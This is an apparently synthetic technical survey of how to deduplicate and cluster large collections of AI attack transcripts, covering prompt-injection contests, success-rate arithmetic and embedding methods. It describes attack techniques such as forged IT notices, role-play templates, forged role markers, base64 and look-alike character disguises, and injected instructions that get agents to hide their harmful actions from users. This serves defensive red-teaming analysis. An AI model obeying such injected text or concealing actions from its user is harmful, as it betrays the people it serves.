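# Clustering and near-duplicate detection for large collections of AI attack transcripts

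## Why large collections of attack transcripts need grouping

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Developers of AI language models have since adopted the term. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them.

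An attack transcript records one attempt to make a model misbehave. It includes the attacker's messages, the model's replies and any tool calls, which are commands the model uses to take actions such as sending an email or editing a file. It helps to distinguish the request, which is the harmful outcome the attacker wants, from the technique, which is the method of getting that request past the model's refusal, such as role play or a fake system message. Attackers also reuse templates, which are pieces of attack text that recur with small changes, often with a different request each time.

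The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report this rate. The rate depends on a rule for what counts as one attempt and on somebody's judgment of what counts as success.

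### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

One such collection comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a recent three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working, such as an email, a web page or a code file, hoping the agent will obey them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results.

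The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent had tools for jobs such as shopping, health care or finance; in 15, it worked inside a software repository; and in 8, it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Every scenario began with a ready-made conversation between a user and the agent, and the contestant filled in one blank in the outside data. To succeed, the contestant's text had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Every score had to exceed 7.

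Contestants could try an attack and read the agent's response without asking for a verdict. An attempt became a submission and went to the judges only when they asked for one. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and sent in 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. These counts already exclude exact duplicates aimed at the same model in the same scenario.

Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives rates from 0.5% for the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5% for the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pooling their counts over all models gives 3.2%. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by submissions instead gives 12.8%. Both calculations are correct, but if one contest reported the first rate and another reported the second, a reader comparing them would see a fourfold difference caused by the choice of denominator rather than by the models.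 Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this kind of mistake to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 responses, which one attack had drawn from two models. All eight agreed on 928 of them, but the success rates they reported still ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders, though only one of those two gaps remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Because a "success" label reflects one judge's decision, anyone grouping transcripts should keep the judge's name with the label.

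### What reviewers need from the collection

Someone has to choose which transcripts people will read, because reading them all would take too long. At two minutes each, one person would need about 288 hours, or seven working weeks, to read the arena's successes, and more than four years to read all the attempts. Gray Swan's previous competition was larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes.

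The team responsible for a model wants a list of distinct problems to fix. In the arena, one template with minor edits accounts for 63 successes in 21 scenarios, and 63 separate tickets would describe that problem poorly. Software security has a fairly clear rule for such cases. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) treats two bug reports as duplicates only when they share the earliest faulty operation, so that one minimal fix blocks both. Language models have no equivalent rule, because there is no single faulty line to identify and a round of retraining may stop one wording of an attack but miss a similar one.

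This affects bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's guardrails, partly because they are hard to deduplicate under a "first reporter wins" rule (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). The programme received only a little over 140 reports on generative AI products in its first year, so the obstacle was the lack of an agreed test for sameness rather than volume. Google's dedicated AI bounty of October 2025 still excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

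Reviewers also need fair counts, which raw collections rarely supply. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant 461,640 times with 208,095 unique prompts, so more than half of the attempts repeated an earlier prompt. Some of that repetition is presumably informative, since contestants could try one message against many of the 64 combinations of model, defence and email retrieval. Other repetition is an artefact of incentives. Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers by the task and found that some filled in a template that asked for insults, changing only the target group and the initial letter. About 50 of their roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

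Automated attackers also repeat themselves. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one language model by trial and error to provoke another into offensive replies. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because training had led it to keep asking what the other model would do if nobody could see it. The success rate therefore measures one weakness and is a very poor estimate of how many weaknesses there are.

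Exact copies are easier to handle when counting attacks than repeated attempts with the same strategy. Dziemian and colleagues note that some contestants made many attempts with a single strategy, which skews the comparison between strategies. They did not know the right way to deduplicate these attempts and left the data as it was.

Finally, shortening the list should not remove anything serious. Perez and colleagues advise examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, since a failure that appears in only a few test cases may be more common once the model is in use. A group's size is a poor guide to severity because templates become popular when they are easy to copy or pay well. Near-identical attacks can also have different outcomes. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the organisers' account of another contest, reports that roughly 9%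 of 1,433 winning attacks had a near-identical version that failed, sometimes with one word changed. A reviewer who keeps one text from such a pair at random has an even chance of discarding the successful one.

### Eight transcripts and two different jobs

The following eight summaries are invented. They are few enough to sort by eye, so readers can see where a method goes wrong.

| Label | Summary of the transcript | Outcome |
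|---|---|---|
| T1 | A forged notice from the IT department asks an email assistant to forward the user's calendar to an outside address. | Success |
| T2 | The same text as T1, character for character, from another participant. | Success |
| T3 | A story about a colleague in a hurry persuades an office assistant to approve an unpaid invoice. | Success |
| T4 | The same story and the same request as T3, with every sentence reworded. | Failure |
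| T5 | A role-play template casts the assistant as a character in a simulated office; the request is to approve an unpaid invoice. | Success |
| T6 | The role-play template of T5, word for word, except that the request is to post a false product review. | Failure |
| T7 | T1 translated into Portuguese. | Failure |
| T8 | An instruction in a spreadsheet cell gets a hospital assistant to switch off a patient's allergy alert. | Success |

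Duplicate removal depends on whether two transcripts are the same attack. T1 and T2 are exact duplicates. T3 and T4 are near-duplicates, which means their texts differ but they count as one attack for most purposes. The reviewer keeps one representative of each group on the reading list and stores the group's size and members with it, so the other copies remain on record.

T7 is harder to classify. A team compiling a list of attack ideas would group it with T1, but a team checking whether safety training carries over to Portuguese would need to keep it separate. Whether two transcripts count as near-duplicates always depends on the stated purpose of the grouping.

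In this literature, a cluster is a group of transcripts that an algorithm places together because they are similar. Which transcripts belong together depends on what one compares. T5 and T6 form a pair when grouped by technique, but grouping by request places T5 with T3 and T4, because the attacker is after the unpaid invoice in all three. The members of a cluster may be quite different attacks, and T5 is not a copy of any other transcript in either grouping.

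People confuse the two jobs because the same arithmetic often serves both. A model trained to place similar texts close together turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 1 because the second list is longer but points in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more.

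Duplicate removal treats two transcripts as the same attack if their similarity score is above a chosen threshold, regardless of what else the collection contains. A clustering algorithm groups the whole collection at once, so adding a thousand new transcripts can move an old one to a different cluster.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do. *SoK* (2026) observes that wrongly merging two reports of operating-system bugs hides a distinct bug, while wrongly keeping them apart wastes effort. The same holds for attack transcripts, which is a reason to merge cautiously. Putting a transcript in the wrong cluster does less harm, because the transcript can still be found there. But reading only one transcript per cluster amounts to very aggressive duplicate removal. In the example, someone who did this after clustering by technique would see only T5 or T6 and miss the other request.

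Merging also changes the success rate. Five of the eight attempts succeeded, or 62.5%. Suppose T2 and T7 count as copies of T1, and T4 counts as a copy of T3, which leaves five groups. If a group succeeds when any member does, the rate is 80%. If only the representative's outcome counts and T4 represents its pair, the rate is 60%. Reports that publish a success rate therefore need to state the merging rule with it.

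### Origins and order of work

Two papers from 2022 began this line of work. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 drew offensive replies from a chatbot. They averaged the word embeddings in each of these 18,444 questions, then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with k-means, which divides a collection into a preset number of groups, each around its own average point. Ganguli and colleagues took 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers, computed an embedding of each transcript from the inner layers of a language model, and used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to a two-dimensional map. They labelled the clumps on the map by hand, including a small one of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation and another about animal abuse. In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues found only these two earlier studies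 that had looked for regions of attack text where a model tends to fail. Their own method clustered attacks by both their meaning and the harmfulness of the model's replies.

Later collections are larger and the tools have changed, but the work falls into much the same steps:

1. Choose the text to compare. This may be the whole transcript or a facet of it, meaning one attribute such as a summary of the request or of the technique. The choice decides whether T5 sits with T3 or with T6.
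2. Turn the chosen text into embeddings.
3. Remove copies. Comparing the wording catches T2, and since it needs no embeddings it can run before step 2 and save some computing. Catching T4 takes a similarity score and a threshold, and T7 takes a decision about translations as well.
4. Cluster the representatives. Doing this after step 3 keeps a much-copied template from pulling the clusters towards itself.
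5. Name the clusters, so that a reviewer can tell what is in them without opening each one. The arena's organisers used language models and a manual check to boil their clusters down to 27 named strategies.
6. Look separately for rare and severe cases. T8 resembles nothing else in the table, and an algorithm may leave it ungrouped or push it into a cluster where it does not belong.
7. Have people check the result against the transcripts themselves, including some pairs that the software merged and some that it kept apart.

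## Choosing which part of a transcript to compare

### Three meanings of "the same attack"

Two transcripts may count as the same attack if they seek the same outcome, if they use the same method, or if one is an edited copy of the other. The eight invented transcripts group differently under each definition.

| Meaning | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | T1, T2, T7 (forward the calendar); T3, T4, T5 (approve the invoice); T6 (post the review); T8 (switch off the alert) | 4 |
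| Same technique | T1, T2, T7 (forged notice); T3, T4 (hurried colleague); T5, T6 (role play); T8 (instruction in a spreadsheet) | 4 |
| Same template | T1, T2; T5, T6; T3, T4, T7 and T8 each alone | 6 |

T4 and T7 match other transcripts when compared by request or by technique, but not by template, because a complete rewording and a translation leave almost no shared wording.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, matches submissions by what they request. Its embedding model, *jailbreak-embeddings-base-onnx*, is meant to give two prompts similar embeddings when they seek the same harmful behaviour, even if one uses role play and the other an academic pretext. By that standard, T3, T4 and T5 are duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues searched the arena data for the opposite case, in which an attack text works in at least three scenarios after changes to one sentence or a few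 words. T5 and T6 are such a pair, but the search would have excluded T6 because T6 failed and the search covered only successful attacks.

The search found five such templates. Four of the groups, including the one with 63 attacks, each came from a single participant, and the fifth came from nine. Grouping by template therefore tends to collect one person's work, whereas grouping by request can bring together people who have never seen each other's attempts. A bounty programme has to avoid paying twice for the same finding, while the contest organisers wanted weaknesses that many models share.

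The bounty programme's choice is complicated by 0DIN's own rule that each jailbreak must now work against at least two kinds of restriction covered by its standard tests. Such a submission has more than one request, so its technique is arguably a better guide to whether somebody has reported it before.

However, there is no natural level of detail for describing a technique. In its *quick start*, 0DIN asks submitters for the exact trick they used and gives switching between languages as an example, which might make T7 a different technique from T1. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), used only seven tactics to classify attacks that experienced red teamers wrote for the company Scale AI. One of the seven covers fictional, urgent and emotional scenarios, so T3, T4, T5 and T6 would form a single group. Broad categories can also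 leave reviewers with very large groups. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, sorted 48,339 attack conversations into eight strategies and put 24,392 of them, about half, under "framing and disguise".

Request and technique are also not fully separable. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, write a prompt *X* as a function of two hidden factors, its goal *G* and its framing *F*:

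*X* = *S*(*G*, *F*)

They built pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, as T3 and T5 do, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal, as T5 and T6 do. They used these pairs to train a small module to split a language model's internal activity into one vector for the goal and one for the framing. They chose not to make the two vectors independent, because not every goal fits every framing. A story about an unpaid invoice, for example, is poorly suited to a request to switch off an allergy alert. Any grouping by technique will therefore still partly reflect the request.

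### What to compare

Comparing only the attacker's text takes the least compute and works best for finding templates. In the arena, an analyst can compare just what contestants put in each scenario's blank slot. In an ordinary chat, the analyst can join the user's messages together and compare those. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots with human and simulated users, compares conversations this way because the user's messages contain no model-generated text.

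This choice leaves out everything the model did. It can also obscure what the attacker requested, since an injected instruction to "approve the item above" doesn't identify the item without the surrounding page.

Some public datasets contain only the attackers' messages, so nothing else can be compared. Li and colleagues, for example, removed every model reply from their dataset for safety. *Conf-Guard* (2026) used a language model to simulate the missing replies, because testing its detector required complete conversations. Simulated replies are a doubtful basis for grouping transcripts, because the human attackers wrote their later messages in answer to the original replies, which the simulation does not reproduce.

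Comparing the model's replies works when the harm is the text itself, because two quite different attacks that extract the same forbidden instructions will produce similar replies. It works badly for failed attacks, because refusals tend to be short and formulaic. T4, T6 and T7 could end up in the same cluster simply because the model refused all three.

Comparing replies is also misleading for agent transcripts. Most arena scenarios required the agent's final reply to hide the attack, so a successful attack often ends in an ordinary-looking email summary or code review, and the evidence is in the tool call. Comparing the tool's name and arguments takes very little compute and would show, for instance, that T1 and T2 sent the same calendar to the same address.

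Comparing the whole conversation avoids having to choose, but text that has nothing to do with the attack can then dominate the result. Many encoders, the models that produce embeddings, compute a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and average them. Take an idealised case in which nine tenths of each transcript is the scenario's own system prompt and tool output. Let *s* be the vector for that shared text, and let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two unrelated attacks, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The two embeddings are 0.9*s* + 0.1*a* and 0.9*s* + 0.1*b*, and their cosine similarity is

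0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99

If the same attack appears in two unrelated scenarios, only the 0.1*a* part matches, and the similarity is 0.01 / 0.82, or about 0.01. Real encoders let neighbouring tokens influence each other, so real scores will be less extreme, but the ranking is still backwards for anyone looking for reused attacks.

Results from Gray Swan's earlier competition fit this. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers embedded the traces of successful attacks and found clusters for particular target behaviours. When they zoomed in on one behaviour's cluster, they could see separate attack strategies.

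A language model can also write a short summary of one facet of each transcript, which the analyst then embeds instead of the transcript. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe *Clio*, a system for studying how people use Anthropic's models, and note that the question given to the summariser determines which conversations end up close together. T4 and T7 should be grouped with their originals whether the question is about the request or the technique, provided the summaries are all in one language.

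For agents, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure that gives the summarising model the task, the full log and the final state of the agent's files. The summaries have to avoid task-specific vocabulary. This matters for attacks too, because otherwise a forged notice in a hospital and one in a bank will look like different techniques.

Summaries discard the exact wording, so they cannot distinguish a copied template from an independent attack that uses the same idea. The summariser also has to process text written to take control of a language model, so it should run without access to tools.

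Summarising short transcripts costs little. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that extracting facets from 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $45, at 2024 prices for a small model. At that rate, summarising all 271,588 arena attempts once would cost about $122. Each 10,000-token transcript would cost about six times as much as a 1,000-token one.

The last option is to give each transcript several technique tags. Li and colleagues had their red teamers pick one dominant tactic per attack, though they acknowledged that attacks often combine tactics. The arena's organisers allowed several, and each attempt received about four tags from their final list of 27 strategies. Multiple tags suit an attack that puts a fake system message inside a role play. But the groups overlap, so their sizes add up to about four times the number of attempts and aren't shares of a total. Tags also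 leave out the order of events and the wording.

Changing the list of tags can mean tagging the whole collection again. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a system for sorting the steps in agent logs, compares several ways of assigning categories. Searching for fixed text patterns needs no model but covers only some of the steps. Embeddings cover every step, take little compute and need computing only once. A generative language model can apply a written definition, but it takes the most compute and has to run again after every edit to the categories. Dar is also trying out "decision models", which take less compute and pick from a fixed set of answers without writing text, but they also have to run again after each edit. For a red-teaming collection, it makes sense to settle the list of techniques on a sample before tagging everything.

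### Long conversations and agent runs

Most of these choices get harder when an attack unfolds over several turns. The Scale AI dataset contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or between five and six per conversation. Li and colleagues found that 91.62% of the successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, took more than one turn. In one of their examples, the attacker first asks for ordinary health information and later asks the model to reverse it. The topic appears only in the opening message and the technique only in the later one, so a comparison that uses just one of these messages will match the transcript with the wrong neighbours. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about detectors, and adds that the hostile part may be in a retrieved document rather than in any message from the attacker.

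Encoders also have a maximum input length. 0DIN's model accepts 512 tokens, and its developers warn against using it on multi-turn conversations because they trained it only on single prompts. The conversations in Hu and colleagues' benchmark average about 1,962 tokens and run from 2 to 102 turns. An encoder that drops everything after token 512 would process about a quarter of the average conversation. If the attacker escalates gradually, the missing three quarters probably contain the harmful request. Hu and colleagues instead keep the latest 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each. This keeps the end of the attack, but in a long conversation it can remove any role play the attacker set up at the start.

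A longer window solves the truncation problem. *PRISM-X* replaced an encoder limited to 256 tokens with one that accepts 8,191, and none of its conversations exceeded the new limit. Dilution remains, though, because the attack is still a small part of a long text.

Joining the turns also takes more computation. In a standard transformer, the type of model behind most encoders, every token interacts with every other. Hu and colleagues calculate that 24 turns of 256 tokens, joined into one sequence of 6,144, need about 37.7 million pairwise interactions per layer, compared with about 1.6 million when the turns are encoded separately.

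If each turn is encoded separately, the encodings still have to be combined. Hu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 14,038 conversations. Plain averaging caught 75.56% of the attacks and falsely flagged 4.62% of the safe conversations. A version that learned which turns and words to weight caught 92.06% and falsely flagged 2.82%. They attribute the gap to dilution, since averaging gives a single hostile turn no more weight than each harmless one. The experiment measured detection rather than grouping, but averaging probably also reduces a hostile turn's effect on similarity scores.

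Hu and colleagues trained the learned version on 98,626 labelled conversations to tell attacks from safe chats. Nothing in that training encourages it to give different techniques different embeddings, so it is not a ready-made replacement.

Recent work on agents represents a run by its individual steps instead of a single vector. Dar's system stores one embedding for each message, tool call and tool result. *Divergent Paths* (2026) clusters the steps into a limited set of states and represents each run as a path through them. Unlike an average, a path preserves the order of events, and an analyst can see where a successful attack diverged from a failed one. But the states are specific to each task, so the method can compare attacks on the same arena scenario but cannot find a template that works in 21 different scenarios.

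Long transcripts also cause problems for summaries. Reviewers found that the main fault in Clio's summaries was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. The summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps with attacks hidden among innocent questions, but a transcript with two harmful requests may still be filed under only one. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool that divides a run into sessions and summarises each. This should reduce omissions, although a transcript then has several summaries and can belong to several groups.

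Some of this matching needs no embeddings. To keep training conversations out of their test set, Hu and colleagues removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation in full, in its first two or more turns, in its last two or more turns, in its first user message, or in its last user message. These broad rules suit that purpose because losing a few test items does little harm. But in a red-teaming collection, matching on the first message alone would merge every attack that opens with the same innocent question.

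### Clean-up before comparison

Clean-up removes differences and similarities that have nothing to do with the attack. The scenario's own text is usually the largest thing to remove. If the organisers know which slot holds the attack, as in the arena, they can cut out everything else exactly. If they don't, they can run each scenario once without an attack and remove only the text that appears in that clean run. This is safer than deleting every passage that appears in many transcripts, which would also delete the most popular attack templates. Long blocks of code may also need to be removed, since Dar finds that they make clustering harder without adding anything relevant to the comparison.

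Role markers, the labels that separate system, user and assistant messages in a log, need more care. Many successful attacks in Gray Swan's earlier competition contained forged markers that made the attacker's text look like a new system prompt. A script that strips every marker would remove the evidence of this technique. The script should remove only the markers that the logging software added, so it has to work from the structured log rather than a flattened text file.

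Attackers also disguise individual characters. The Scale AI attack that reverses health information uses full-width letters, which look almost normal but have different character codes. Unicode's standard NFKC normalisation converts them to ordinary letters. It does not convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", so that substitution needs a separate table of look-alikes.

Base64 rewrites any data using 64 common characters, converting three bytes at a time into four characters. Adding one letter at the start of a message shifts every later group of three, so two nearly identical messages can have almost nothing in common until they are decoded. Some disguises have no standard decoder. Hu and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks in which the user first defines a private code of substituted words, and decoding them requires the definitions given earlier in the same conversation.

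Decoding makes the request easier to compare, but it removes the technique. If someone had sent T1 in base64, the decoded text would be an exact duplicate of T1, and a team testing whether its model resists encoded instructions would lose that test case. The cleaned text should go in a new field beside the unchanged original, with a note of each change, such as "decoded from base64" or "translated from Portuguese". The note can serve as a technique tag, and anyone rerunning the attack still has the exact characters the model received.

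## What sentence embeddings measure in attack text

An encoder turns the cleaned text into an embedding. The encoder's training examples largely determine whether similarity scores reflect the request, the technique or something else, and those examples rarely include attacks.

### From text to vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The layers of a transformer then update each token's vector based on the other tokens. A text of 300 tokens produces 300 vectors, and a step called pooling reduces them to one.

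The usual way to combine token vectors into one vector for the whole text comes from *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). *Sentence-BERT* compared using the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, taking the largest value in each dimension across tokens, and averaging, and made averaging the default. Many newer encoders are built from text-generating language models and use the last token's vector instead, because only the last token in those models has access to the whole text.

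Most encoders finish by dividing the vector by its own length, which is called normalisation. Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the normalised embedding is (0.6, 0.8). If a second text averages to (12, 5), with length 13, the cosine similarity of the two is

(3 × 12 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 56 / 65 ≈ 0.86

Once both embeddings are normalised, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the top alone gives the same 0.86.

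Pooling a transformer's outputs works badly without further training. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the outputs of BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words, and compared the cosine similarities with human ratings on seven datasets of sentence pairs. The average rank correlation was 54.81, on a scale where 100 is perfect. GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, reached 61.32. After further training on sentence pairs, the BERT-based encoder reached 74.89.

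For that training, they ran two copies of the network with identical weights, one on each sentence of a pair. The training set had about a million pairs, each labelled to show whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They trained another version on triplets, each with an anchor text *a*, a similar text *p* and a different text *n*. Training reduces this quantity, in which the bars stand for the straight-line distance between two embeddings:

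max(|*a* − *p*| − |*a* − *n*| + 1, 0)

T3 can serve as the anchor, with its rewording T4 as the similar text and the hospital attack T8 as the different one. If T4 is 0.4 away from T3 and T8 is 0.9 away, T8 is only 0.5 further away than T4, so training adjusts the weights. It stops adjusting them for this triplet once T8 is at least 1 further away than T4. Training that pulls similar texts together and pushes different ones apart is called contrastive training.

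Whoever labels the examples decides what "similar" means in the formula. If the trainer labels T5 and T6 as similar and T5 and T3 as different, the encoder learns to compare texts by technique. With the opposite labels, it learns to compare them by request, which is what 0DIN wanted from its fine-tuned encoder.

Embedding each sentence separately also makes large collections manageable. BERT on its own compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych used. Their encoder needed about 5 seconds to embed the same sentences and 0.01 seconds to compare them. At BERT's speed, comparing every pair of the arena's 271,588 attempts would take more than five years.

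Current encoders still use contrastive training, usually on top of a language model. For example, Jina AI built *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) from a small Qwen3 language model, combining contrastive training for particular tasks with distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce a larger encoder's embeddings. The Jina model accepts about 32,000 tokens, enough for most of the conversations and many of the agent logs described so far.

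### Why a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Contrastive training only requires similar texts to be closer together than different ones, so unrelated texts can have similarity scores far above zero, and in practice they often do.

A similarity threshold that works with one encoder can't be carried over to another, or even to a new version of the same one. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) compared four encoders on the same 300 speeches. The average cosine similarity over all pairs was 0.909 with multilingual-e5-large, 0.552 with BGE-M3, 0.496 with mpnet-base-v2 and 0.492 with LaBSE. A score of 0.85 would therefore be below average with multilingual-e5-large but a strong match with LaBSE.

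Scores like these arise when all the embeddings share a large common component. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If an encoder adds a third entry of 3 to both, the similarity of (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) is 0.9, although the texts they represent have no more in common than before. Subtracting the collection's average embedding from every vector removes much of this component, but the scores then change whenever the collection does. Reporting where a score falls among the scores of random pairs from the same collection is often simpler.

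An encoder with a high average similarity may still rank pairs well. In the same study, multilingual-e5-large was the best of the four encoders at placing a relevant speech near the top of search results. It was still rejected because its embeddings were too tightly packed for density-based clustering, which needs crowded regions separated by emptier ones.

With all four encoders, speeches on the same topic in different languages had a lower average similarity than the collection as a whole (0.523 versus 0.552 for BGE-M3). The score evidently depends on language as well as topic, so T7 may score lower against T1 than its meaning would suggest.

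### Subject matter usually outweighs technique

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the similarity between attack prompts comes from the request and how much from the technique. They combined 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with five techniques from the Déjà Vu catalogue and nine persuasion techniques from the PAP catalogue. A language model wrote a prompt for each combination. They embedded the prompts with two widely used encoders and averaged the cosine similarities.

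| Techniques from | Encoder | Same request and technique | Same request only | Same technique only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the request lowered the average by 0.28 to 0.37, between two and five times as much as changing the technique, which lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13. Clustering such embeddings would therefore mostly group the attacks by request, which fits the behaviour-specific clusters that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found in successful agent attacks.

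The comparison lacks a column for pairs that share neither request nor technique. If such pairs also score around 0.35 to 0.40, a shared technique adds almost nothing to the similarity. Also, a single language model wrote each prompt from scratch, whereas human attackers often paste a long template around a short request. T5 and T6 share nearly all their wording, so an encoder may well place them close together. But it would be matching the template, and it could still miss a third role play written from scratch.

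Some encoders accept a written instruction about what to compare, but they may not follow it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. An ordinary encoder grouped the solutions by subject, such as time and distance, money, and counting objects. An encoder instructed to group them by style of reasoning produced much the same groups. That encoder was a 2023 model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a team should check before relying on them.

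Jiang and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short label. They clustered solutions using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". One group contained solutions organised by words such as "first" and "then", and another those linked by "so" and "since". An analyst could try the same with features for role play or forged authority.

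This method has some limitations for attack text. It takes more computation than ordinary embeddings, and the service that Jiang and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens. They also note that Goodfire, the company that supplied the features, had removed many of the harmful ones. Their removal probably affects grouping by request more than grouping by technique.

*STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, distinguishes them from ordinary embeddings, which developers optimise to group documents by topic. Style embeddings are meant to group documents by author or by features such as formality. However, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) finds that one set of style embeddings still contains a large amount of information about content. Style is also a poor stand-in for technique, because two people can use the same forged system message in very different prose,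 and one contestant may write role plays and fake notices in the same voice.

### Taking the request out

If the request dominates the embedding, one remedy is to subtract it. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, do this in JailExpert, an automated attack system that groups past attacks. For each attack they embed the full prompt *J* and the plain harmful request *I*, using the encoder Φ, and take the difference:

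Δ = Φ(*J*) − Φ(*I*)

They then group the attacks by Δ. To see why this can work, suppose an embedding has four entries, one each for the invoice request, the review request, role play and the hurried-colleague story. T3 is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), T5 is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and T6 is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0). The plain invoice request is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the plain review request is (0, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the plain invoice request from T5 leaves (−0.2, 0, 0.6, 0), which is mostly role play.

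The method fails when an attack encodes its request so thoroughly that the attack's embedding records only the encoding. The embedding then has no request component to remove, so the subtraction introduces a negative one. The table includes this case, with one entry for each of two encodings in place of the role play and the story.

| Pair | Similarity of full embeddings | Similarity after subtraction |
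|---|---|---|
| T5 and T3: same request, different technique | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| T5 and T6: same technique, different request | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Encoded attacks: same request, different encoding | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Encoded attacks: same encoding, different request | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Subtraction reversed the ranking for the first two pairs, as intended, but it made the results much worse for the encoded attacks, which the full embeddings had separated perfectly by technique.

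Wang and colleagues tested the idea on attacks from four automated methods, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They judged the groups with a plot, which showed the methods separating, and with the silhouette score. This score compares a point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A good score means the groups are compact and well separated, but they could be compact for reasons unrelated to technique. Automated methods also tend to leave distinctive wording in all their output, so human attacks are likely to be harder to separate.

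Subtraction requires the plain request as a separate text. Benchmarks and contests with assigned targets have one for every attempt. A bug bounty report may not, in which case a language model would have to write it and might leave something out. Differing languages are also a problem, because subtracting an English request from T7, which is in Portuguese, leaves the difference between the languages mixed in with the technique.

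Song and colleagues instead remove the request with a transformation called LEACE. They label each attack with its request, then fit LEACE to change the embeddings just enough that no linear classifier can recover the label. With 104 requests, LEACE removes at most 103 directions from a 3,072-dimensional embedding. This method needs several attacks per request but no separate embedding of the plain request, so it avoids the minus-sign problem.

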